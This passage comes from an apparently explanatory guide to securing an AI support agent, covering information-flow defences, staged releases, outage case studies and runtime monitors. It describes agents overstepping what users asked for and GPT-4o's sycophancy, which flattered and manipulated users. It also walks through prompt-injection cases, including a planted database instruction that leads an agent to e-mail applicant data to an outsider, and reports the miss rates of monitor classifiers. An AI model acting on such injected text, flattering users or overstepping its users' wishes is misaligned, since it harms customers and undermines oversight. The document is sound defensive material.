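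The tracking software can be wrong too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only if the program runs the line that changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip that line, the variable can reveal the secret while still being labelled public. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a line of text could make the value count as trusted. Their own interpreter has a computer-checked proof that rules out this class of error, but people must still label the data sources correctly and put checks on the right tools. FIDES has a narrower guarantee by design, which stops the direct copying of confidential data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

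Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator put the applicants' details into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database then made the third agent e-mail the details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. A reviewer therefore has to check each place where one agent passes text to another.

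CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user and the tool definitions. A support agent's user is a customer, who may be the attacker, so a plan based only on the user's request may already be malicious. The shop would still have to pin the e-mail tool's definition or replace it with one of its own.

### A new e-mail path for the support agent

The shop's e-mail tool currently takes a recipient, a subject and a message, and the model fills in all three after reading the order record. A note to the courier could therefore make the model send a customer's order history to a stranger. The shop can prevent this without CaMeL, because its agent only needs to write to the customer in the conversation. It can redesign the path as follows.

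1. When a customer signs in, ordinary code attaches the account number to the conversation. The model can't change it.
2. The order lookup returns only that account's orders.
3. The model gets a new tool, `email_customer(subject, message)`, whose definition the shop writes. The tool has no field for a recipient.
4. When the model calls the tool, the shop's code looks up the confirmed address for the attached account. It sends the e-mail company a request with that one address and no copies, and rejects a subject that contains a line break, which some mail software would read as the start of a new field.
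5. Only this code holds the password for the e-mail service. The rest of the agent runs in a sandbox that can't reach the service directly.

If the model supplied an order number and the code sent the message to that order's owner, a note could still change the recipient by getting the model to supply a different number. The address also has to come from the customer's account, not the order record, because a guest can type any address at checkout. Guests would first have to confirm an address through a link, and the shop would store it separately.

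An auditor who has read this code could certify the following claim:

> In this version of the program, every request to the e-mail service has exactly one recipient, the confirmed address of the account signed in to the conversation. This is true whatever text appears in order records, help pages, delivery reports or customers' messages, and whatever the language model outputs.

The auditor has to confirm that no other code can use the e-mail service and that nothing the model returns can affect the address lookup. Taint analysis is informative here because the recipient no longer passes through the model. The claim relies on the sign-in system, the process for confirming addresses and the e-mail company delivering messages as requested, so the auditor should list all three as assumptions.

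The second step, restricting the lookup, matters as much as leaving out the recipient field. Without that restriction, an attacker who is a customer with a confirmed address could ask by e-mail for other people's orders and receive them at that address, which the claim permits.

A note can still influence whether the agent sends e-mails, how many it sends and what they say, including a promise of a refund that the shop never approved. Customers also lose some convenience, since anyone who wants a receipt sent to an accountant now has to forward it or ask a member of staff.

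## Releasing changes to settings, prompts and models in stages

The shop's new e-mail path limits who can receive e-mails, whatever the help pages contain, but a badly edited page can still make the agent give wrong advice to 70 customers an hour. Someone therefore has to decide how each new page, setting, prompt or model reaches the live system. Software teams commonly send new code to a few machines first and watch them before sending it to the rest. Settings and other fetched content often skip both this step and code review.

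*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), by Tang, Kooburat and colleagues, describes how Facebook managed thousands of configuration changes to its live service every day. Engineers wrote settings as code, so each change got a colleague's review and automatic checks. Facebook could then try the new setting on a few servers, for example 20, then on a cluster of thousands, and stop the release if the servers' health got worse. The paper also distinguishes mistakes in a setting from correct settings that expose an old fault in the code.

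### Six steps for a new help page

Suppose an editor at the shop changes the help page on damaged goods to say that customers must report damage within 48 hours. The new page could reach customers as follows.

1. *Format check.* A program rejects a page that is too long or links to another company's site. For `max_refund`, this step is the range check from $0 to $200.
2. *Test against the real consumer.* The shop loads the page into a copy of the agent, with the same code, prompt and model snapshot, and runs its test conversations.
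3. *Small first group.* The live agent uses the new page for 10% of customers. Each customer stays in one group, so nobody gets both versions.
4. *Automatic comparison.* Software compares the groups over the same hours, for example on refunds paid, cases passed to staff and requests for a photograph.
5. *Waiting time.* The shop doesn't enlarge the first group until it has had a set number of days and conversations.
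6. *A way back.* The old page stays available, and software restores it if the comparison goes badly.

Before a release starts, the shop should choose the figures that would stop it, because an editor who wants the new page can usually explain away a bad number afterwards. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its *Code Orange* (2025) describes a rule that every team must define in advance what counts as a failed software release and what happens next. The company did not apply this rule to settings until that winter.

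### What a first group can reveal

If a bad setting crashes every machine within a minute, sending it to 100,000 machines at once crashes all of them. If the operator first sends it to 1% and waits ten minutes, only 1,000 crash. The main advantage of a staged release over a format check is that nobody has to anticipate the fault.

Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. The shop has about 1,670 conversations a day, so a 1% group would include only 17, probably none of them about damaged goods. A fault that affects 1 conversation in 1,000 would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in that group on the first day. With 10% of conversations for a week, the chance rises to about 69%, but a single failure would hardly change the comparison between the groups. Small operators therefore need larger first groups and longer waits than big internet companies do.

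Other faults appear only after the waiting time, such as one in a report that runs on the first of the month. Some appear only under full load, since 1% of machines may not overload a database that every machine shares. An attacker can also wait until everyone has the content and then make it harmful, as the people behind the cloned skills did.

### Content that had never met the program

CrowdStrike's security software, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the core of Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released sensor software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It released new detection rules separately, in files that sensors downloaded from the cloud. It did not release these files in stages, so customers who had chosen an older sensor version still got the newest rules.

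At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, and Windows machines that loaded them crashed. The company withdrew the rules 78 minutes later, but many machines crashed again at every restart and needed repair by hand. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million machines. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 fields for this type of rule, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because all earlier rules of this type, including the test rules, accepted anything in the last field. One of the July rules had a specific criterion for that field. The validation program passed this rule because it relied on the definitions file, and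 the sensor then tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist.

CrowdStrike did not test these particular rules in a real sensor, which would probably have crashed the test machine. Releasing the rules in stages would also have helped, although a first stage of 1% of the 8.5 million machines would still have reached 85,000. CrowdStrike puts each sensor release through Microsoft's certification tests, which use the rule files current at the time. The certificate therefore covered f(A, E₀, u), but the crash came from a later external state.

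CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. The company now tests every new rule, releases rules to progressively larger groups with a wait after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The length check should last, because it works even if someone skips a step in the release process. Outsiders can't easily confirm that every update still goes through all the groups.

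Releasing code in stages did not prevent a failure at Google Cloud. Its Service Control program checks requests to Google's services, including whether a customer has exceeded a quota. On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing a new quota check region by region. According to Google's report, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces, the faulty part of the code never ran during this release because it needed a new kind of policy to trigger it.

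That policy arrived on 12 June with some fields unintentionally blank, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the restarting programs overloaded the same database. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also brought down its status page.

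The staged release had tested the code only with the policies that existed at the time. Google also needed to test it with malformed policies and to release the policy data in stages. It promised to copy such data gradually, even where the business wants it everywhere at once, and to keep new features off by default. Google Cloud (2026) reports another outage this August, which lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes and was centred on one region. A mostly regional outage is better than a worldwide one, but it doesn't show whether the promised change to policy data is working.

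### Cloudflare's three outages

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a bot. A *feature file* lists the traits the model considers. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and in 2025 each one went straight to the whole network. On 18 November, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The program that reads the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the program stopped with an error, and visitors got error pages. Cloudflare (2025) also says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the two figures probably count different things.

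Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but nobody was checking its effect on the file. For a while, the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. According to the times in the original report, most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, though the company's later plan gives the length of the failure as two hours and ten minutes.

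Checking the file's size, and using the previous file if the check failed, would have prevented most of the damage. Cloudflare trusted the file because the company had made it. Cloudflare later promised to check its own files as strictly as content from users.

Cloudflare had not finished this work when its network failed again on 5 December. Engineers were gradually increasing a memory limit to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned the tool off by disabling a rule through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They had never disabled that type of rule this way, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The failure affected about 28% of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

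Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the third outage came from the repair programme itself. Cloudflare had written a task to automate a risky manual job, the deletion of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the task's request for blocks awaiting deletion left a value empty, so the server returned every block. The task had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

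The task deleted the blocks gradually, so three quarters of them were still in place when it was stopped. But it had no planned pause and no limit on how much it could delete. The tests had covered a customer's request to remove a block, but not the task acting by itself. Undoing the deletions took much longer than stopping the task, since some customers had lost related settings as well. The last blocks were restored about five hours after the first had disappeared, although the report gives the total duration as six hours and seven minutes.

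Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had completed the programme. A system called Snapstone now packages settings and files, releases them gradually and restores the old version if the network's health declines. If a server can't read a new feature file, it keeps the old one. The February outage happened before this work was complete, so it doesn't show that the finished system fails. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly, and a customer might reasonably ask about the exceptions.

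### A prompt that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt, or standing instructions, of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. The new prompt required a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts.

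xAI therefore had a review, but the live system would run a prompt that had not passed it. A digital signature added at the end of the review would have let the system reject the new text. Even without one, a small first group and a few hundred ordinary questions would very likely have exposed the change.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch around the clock for bad answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February. These measures don't seem to have been enough, since The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later had to reverse other prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders criticise it, but doesn't delay its release until someone has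 tested it.

### When the provider changes the model

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had been through most of the six steps. The company ran its standard tests, had experts talk to the new model, and gave it to a small number of ChatGPT users to compare with the old one. The test results were generally good, and the users liked the new model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, between 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

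The new model was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

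The comparison between groups of users was a poor way to find this fault because it relied on similar ratings, and people may well give more approval to a model that flatters them. A larger first group would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from live use. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

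OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user comparisons looked good. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, includes a sycophancy evaluation, so the company kept at least that part of its promise. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company would now listen to a few uneasy experts.

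A similar update could explain why the shop's agent began waiving the photograph more often for upset customers. Unless the shop uses a dated snapshot, it may receive such an update without being told. OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the April change because it expected the effect to be subtle. In less than a week, ChatGPT users got a new model, then a new prompt, then the old model again, so a test run during those days could have measured any of these three versions.

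If the provider offers dated snapshots of its model, the shop can treat each new one as a separate release. It reruns its tests, including every attack that once succeeded, then moves 10% of conversations to the new snapshot and keeps the rest on the old one. It should start well before the provider retires the old snapshot, because after that it can't switch back. If there are no snapshots, the shop can run a fixed set of conversations every day and compare the results, although it will usually detect a change only after customers have encountered it. In both cases, the comparison should include measures that don't depend on customers' approval, such as how often the agent followed the rule on photographs.

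### When waiting is expensive

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a serious reason to send content out quickly. Attackers change their methods, and a new detection rule can't stop attacks that happen before it arrives. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the attack spreads and how often updates are faulty.

Suppose a company has a million machines, and an attack infects 1 in 100,000 unprotected machines each hour. A new rule would stop the attack. If the company sends the rule to 1% of machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, about 10 of the others will be infected in that hour. Suppose also that 1 update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it. Sending updates to all machines at once would then cause an average of 100 crashes per update, and the 1% stage would reduce that to 1. The delay prevents an average of 99 crashes but allows about 10 infections,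 so it is worthwhile unless an infection is about ten times as bad as a crash. If the attack infected 1% of unprotected machines an hour, the same delay would allow about 9,900 infections, and the company should send the rule out much faster.

Changes that need to go out quickly can still be released in stages. The faults in CrowdStrike's rules, Google's policy and Cloudflare's two changes of 2025 all appeared within minutes of reaching live machines, so a first stage lasting ten minutes instead of an hour would probably still have caught them.

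Several of these changes went through the fast channel but could have waited. CrowdStrike's July rules were meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The testing tool that Cloudflare turned off in December had no effect on customers' traffic. Cloudflare concluded in its *Code Orange* plan that near-instant global changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

Operators can therefore keep a fast channel for a short list of emergency changes and send everything else through the stages. The shop's list might look like this:

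| Change | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower `max_refund` or switch off the refund tool | Fast | Staff take over the cases |
| Withdraw a help page | Fast | The agent passes customers with that problem to staff |
| Raise `max_refund` within the approved range | Stages, over a day | The shop can't easily recover refunds |
| Reword a help page or the prompt | Stages, over a week | The effect may be rare or hard to predict |
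| Change the model snapshot | Full tests, then stages over two weeks | Every reply could change |

The program also needs a safe default for content that fails a check. It can usually keep the last good version, as Cloudflare's servers now do. If there is none, it must either *fail open* by carrying on without the check or *fail closed* by refusing the action. Google chose to let requests through when a quota check fails, which seems right for quotas but would be dangerous for password checks. The shop's refund code already fails closed, because staff handle all refunds when the limit is missing.

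A default that nobody has thought through can do damage without an obvious failure. In November, Cloudflare's older program did not crash on the bad feature file, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots turned away real people. Keeping the last good version also does harm if the old content is the problem, such as a help page with a wrong safety warning. It would let an attacker who can get new detection rules rejected keep the old ones in force.

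Emergency changes need practice too. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used an off switch on a new type of rule. Every few months, the shop could set `max_refund` to $0 on a quiet morning and check that refunds stop and that the cases reach staff.

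## Monitoring and stopping actions at run time

An off switch for refunds is useful only after somebody has noticed that refunds are going wrong. If the cause is a note that a customer wrote this morning, no test or staged release will have revealed it, so the shop needs a check that runs while the agent works. Such checks can delay customers and raise false alarms, so they should take over only where the earlier methods run out. That is the case when three conditions all hold:

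- Nobody can fix the content beforehand.
- The design can't limit the content's effects enough.
- Whether harm occurs depends on what arrives. A fault that pays every refund twice does harm whatever the customer writes, so the developer should correct it before release.

The help pages don't meet the first condition, because the shop can pin them. A single refund doesn't meet the second, because the code caps it at $200. But a note can still lead the agent to issue several refunds on one order or e-mail a promise the shop never approved, and both cases meet all three conditions.

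### Blocking, alerting and recording

A monitor can block an action before it takes effect, alert somebody afterwards, or only record what happened. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) makes a similar distinction between *runtime verification*, which flags a violation, *runtime adaptation*, which reacts to one to reduce the damage, and *runtime enforcement*, which prevents it.

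Whether the monitor should stop an action or only send an alert depends mainly on whether staff can undo the action. If a shop's agent asks a customer for an unnecessary second photograph, an alert is enough, because an employee can apologise and drop the request. The shop can't easily recover a refund and can't recall an e-mail at all, so the monitor has to stop both before they are sent. Delaying an action sometimes makes it reversible. If e-mails stay in an outbox for ten minutes, an employee who gets an alert can still delete one, at least during working hours.

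Recording lets staff find out later why the agent acted as it did, though it does nothing for the customer concerned. The shop's order database keeps only the current text of each note, so the log has to contain the note as the model received it. It should also identify the help page, settings, tool definitions and model snapshot in use at the time. The log is full of personal details, so the shop has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

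To block an action, a monitor must detect it in time and have the power to stop it. A monitor that reads the e-mail company's delivery reports learns of each message too late. One that checks the refund tool is no use if the agent can also reach the payment service another way. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what a monitor can do about them:

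| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an e-mail |
| Insertable | No | Yes | An extra delay before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | An editor's change to a help page |

The last example is the shop's. A reviewer can go through the agent's tools and check that every irreversible action is in one of the table's first two rows.

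### Two rules for the support agent

Suppose the shop gives the agent a second e-mail tool, so that it can write to couriers and manufacturers about damaged parcels. The auditor's claim that every e-mail goes to the customer's confirmed address doesn't cover this new version. The shop therefore wants a monitor with two rules:

1. Refunds on one order never total more than $200.
2. After the agent has read a customer's free text, it sends no e-mail to an outside address, meaning any address except that customer's confirmed one.

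To turn a rule into a monitor, a programmer decides which events matter, what state the monitor must store, and how each event changes that state. The first rule needs a running total for each order. The monitor for the second rule is a variant of Schneider's two-state automaton, with one bit that records whether the agent has read any free text.

```
on refund(order, amount):
    if total[order] + amount > 200: block
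    else: add amount to total[order] and allow

on read(source):
    if source contains a customer's free text: text_read = yes
    allow

on email(recipient):
    if text_read = yes and recipient is outside: block
    else: allow
```

In a live chat, the customer's first message is already free text, so the agent can't write to outsiders and has to leave that to staff. The new tool is useful when the warehouse starts a run with just an order number and a damage code. One such run might go as follows, with `max_refund` at $100:

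| Event | Total on order 4127 | Free text read? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price and damage code | $0 | No | Allow |
| E-mail the courier's claims office | $0 | No | Allow |
| Refund $90 | $90 | No | Allow |
| Read the customer's note and complaint | $90 | Yes | Allow |
| Refund $90 | $180 | Yes | Allow |
| E-mail the customer's confirmed address | $180 | Yes | Allow |
| E-mail an address given in the note | $180 | Yes | Block |
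| Refund $40 | $180 | Yes | Block, because the total would be $220 |

The refund code alone would have allowed all three refunds, since each is under $100. The monitor also blocked the e-mail without checking whether the note was malicious, so it would have blocked an honest customer's request to write to a repair shop as well.

The monitor has to keep the refund total across conversations, or a customer could get another $200 by starting a new chat. If two conversations about one order run at once, the monitor might read a total of $90 in both and allow another $100 in each, so it has to check and update the total in a single step. It should count a refund when it sends the request and subtract it only if the payment service confirms a failure, because a timeout may hide a payment that went through. The single bit can also get lost between runs, so if the agent saves a summary of a complaint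 and reads it the next day, the monitor should still treat the summary as free text.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

Runtime verification tools usually take a rule written in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and automatically build a monitor from it. After each event, the monitor gives a verdict of true, false or "?" (undecided), in the notation of the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026). *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that a monitor may give a verdict of true or false only if no later event could change it.

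| Rule | Can the verdict become "violated"? | Can it become "satisfied"? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on order 4127 never total more than $200 | Yes, when a refund takes the total past $200 | No, another refund could follow |
| This customer eventually gets an answer | No, the answer could still come | Yes, when it arrives |
| This customer gets an answer within ten minutes | Yes, when the time is up | Yes, if it arrives in time |
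| Every complaint, now and in future, eventually gets an answer | No | No |

The first rule is a safety property, so a monitor can detect every violation. If the monitor has reported nothing, the rule has not been violated so far. A status page that shows "satisfied" would still be wrong as long as refunds remain possible, because a later refund could violate the rule.

No monitor can decide whether the agent satisfies the last rule, because at any point the agent might still answer every waiting complaint or might ignore the next one. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that must reach its destination and leave it infinitely often.

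A rule can also combine both kinds, as in "the first refund is under $100, and every complaint eventually gets an answer". If the first refund is $150, the monitor can report a violation at once. If it is $90, the monitor will never reach a verdict. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) studies rules that monitors can check only partially, and points out that people usually discard them. The shop would do better to keep the checkable half and give the other half a deadline.

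A verdict can also stay undecided because the monitor lacks information. The definition in *Runtime Verification* depends on what the observer could observe. If staff issue refunds through a separate program that doesn't report to the monitor, the monitor may count $180 in refunds on an order that has already had $300 refunded.

Some temporal logics also measure how close a run is to a violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one that suits robots because it was developed for continuous signals. The same idea works for refunds. After the second $90 refund, order 4127 is $20 from its limit, and the shop could alert an employee before the monitor has to block a refund.

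### Rule languages for agents

Few operators will write temporal logic by hand, so researchers have designed simpler languages. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one in which a rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In its example, the request is to transfer $100 to Bob, who might be the user's son or a new colleague with the same name. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break so that it can plan again.

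Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that runs programs, using 25 types of risky request and 30 requests of each type. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, the agent hadn't written the fault the request asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules caught 91% of the rest. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs that could leak information through side channels. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. All the requests were meant to be risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

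In a test with a household robot, rules reduced hazardous actions to zero in all ten categories of danger, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In both tests, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same dangers they tested, so the rules could easily miss an unfamiliar danger.

OpenAI's model o1 wrote some of the rules. For the robot, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of all dangerous actions. One generated rule banned pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. Checking a rule's conditions was fast, averaging 2.8 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose tasks took about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot.

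Other systems are built for rules that cover a series of calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) places AgentSpec among systems that check each call separately, and proposes a temporal logic that can also express time limits and compare data from different calls. AgentSpec does let a condition use the history of the run, so the shop could write its refund total as a condition, but custom code would then have to calculate the total correctly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and checks the whole sequence before the call runs. For example, it can refuse a call because the agent hasn't yet used the authentication tool. *AgentLTL* (2026) ties each call to the specific thing it acts on, which the shop needs for a rule about one order.

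### Models as monitors

Ordinary code can't judge whether an e-mail promises too much, but a second language model can act as the monitor. The best documented example is Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, described earlier as a defence against prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier built on the model Sonnet 4.6 receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tool outputs. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. However, without the tool outputs, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

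The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, but had not asked it to overwrite the project's history.

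Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, after comparing it with the human approval it would replace. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users do, but users approve 97% of real requests, so the gap is probably large in practice too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

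Results are much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Claude Code allows edits inside the project without calling the classifier, partly to avoid the delay. But auto mode still missed 70% of forbidden actions of the kinds that the classifier does check.

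The shop would have to adapt this design. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, but the support agent's users are customers, and a refund that a customer requests but doesn't deserve would still match the request. The shop's classifier would have to compare actions with the shop's own policy, and the shop would have to measure the classifier's error rates on its own conversations.

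### Nine real alarms among 509

Suppose that 10 of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations are bad, meaning that the agent gives away money or information it shouldn't. A monitor detects 90% of the bad conversations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others:

real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms: 0.01 × 49,990 ≈ 500

share of alarms that are real: 9 / 509 ≈ 1.8%

An employee who spent five minutes on each of the 509 alarms would need about 42 hours a month, and would find one bad conversation for every 57 alarms checked.

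Better detection would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 would produce one more real alarm and the same 500 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 50 false alarms, so about 15% of all alarms would be real. Alternatively, every alarm could go to a slower second check. If that check had the monitor's original error rates and made its mistakes independently of the monitor, about 8 real alarms and 5 false ones would remain. In practice, two checks that read the same conversation tend to make some of the same mistakes. Auto mode's second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

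The shop also has to know whether a published false-alarm rate is per action or per conversation. If the rate is 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation with 10 independent actions is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 4%. That would affect nearly 2,000 conversations a month. Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after each alarm. Blocking an action that the agent can replace with a safer one delays the customer by a few seconds, while an alert takes up five minutes of an employee's time.

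### The Simplex design

Aircraft engineers have worked for decades on how to supervise a controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. A system installed less than two years earlier then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

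The system uses the *Simplex* design, which has an unverified primary controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The primary controller can be a pilot, a neural network or any complicated program. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues date the name to 1998 in *ASTM F3269*. The safety argument relies on the backup and the switch, so it still holds if someone replaces the primary controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as the basis for supervising machines that contain learned components.

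The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes slow it at a rate a, and the monitor takes a time τ to react, it needs a distance of at least

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres during a half-second delay and another 25 metres while braking at 8 metres per second squared. To enforce a rule against hitting a wall, the monitor must therefore act by the time the wall is 35 metres away.

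Switching too early also causes problems. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and found in test flights that pilots didn't mind an intervention in the last 1.5 seconds.

The standards body ASTM set out requirements for this approach in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which was written with unmanned aircraft in mind. The standard requires a designer to work out where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and where a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and to allow operation only where both are available. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and should set an acceptable false-alarm rate.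 According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and the recovery function need the level of assurance required for the task of the unverified function they supervise. A manufacturer can then upgrade that function after certification with little change to the approval. ASTM warns designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed function.

A reviewer of an AI agent would also like the certificate to stay valid when the model changes. The shop has this for refund totals, because the monitor's arithmetic doesn't depend on the model, but not for misleading e-mails, because there is no equivalent of the braking-distance equation for working out when a conversation is about to go wrong.

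### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Stopping an agent partway through a task may leave a customer worse off than letting it finish. If an agent is exchanging a broken coffee machine for a more expensive one, and the monitor stops it after it has charged the difference but before it has reserved the new machine, the customer has paid for a machine that nobody has set aside. If the agent had reserved the machine first, stopping it between the two steps would have left only a reservation, which can expire by itself. The shop's code can enforce that order by refusing a charge without a reservation.

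The shop also needs a recovery function, which should be ordinary code without a language model so that a reviewer can read it. When the monitor triggers it, the function could switch off the refund and e-mail tools for that conversation, tell the customer in a fixed message that a member of staff will reply, extend any reservation, and give staff a list of the completed steps and the blocked one. The message should appear in the chat window, because the e-mail company may be the source of the problem.

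Because both a monitor and a recovery function are required, reviewers can check, for each step the agent can take, whether the monitor would detect a mistake and whether the recovery function could handle the situation the step creates. If the warehouse can't call back a parcel, the system can't recover well from wrongly dispatching a replacement, so an employee should approve each dispatch.

Long tasks have too many intermediate states for anyone to examine them all beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in groups of robots and aircraft by checking the backup controller's output at run time, so nobody has to prove the controller safe in advance. The machine always has a backup plan that has passed the check, and uses it if the next one fails. An agent could work the same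 way. Before each step, it would propose how to end the task safely from the resulting state, and ordinary code would check that every action in the proposal is available and permitted. If the check failed, the system would carry out the last plan that passed instead of taking the step. The guarantee would be weaker than for an aircraft, because actions on other companies' systems may have changed or disappeared by the time the agent needs them.

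The fallback relies partly on staff, whose time is limited. A faulty model update could send them all 70 conversations an hour, when they normally handle five. The shop should set a limit on waiting cases, above which the agent stops accepting new conversations.

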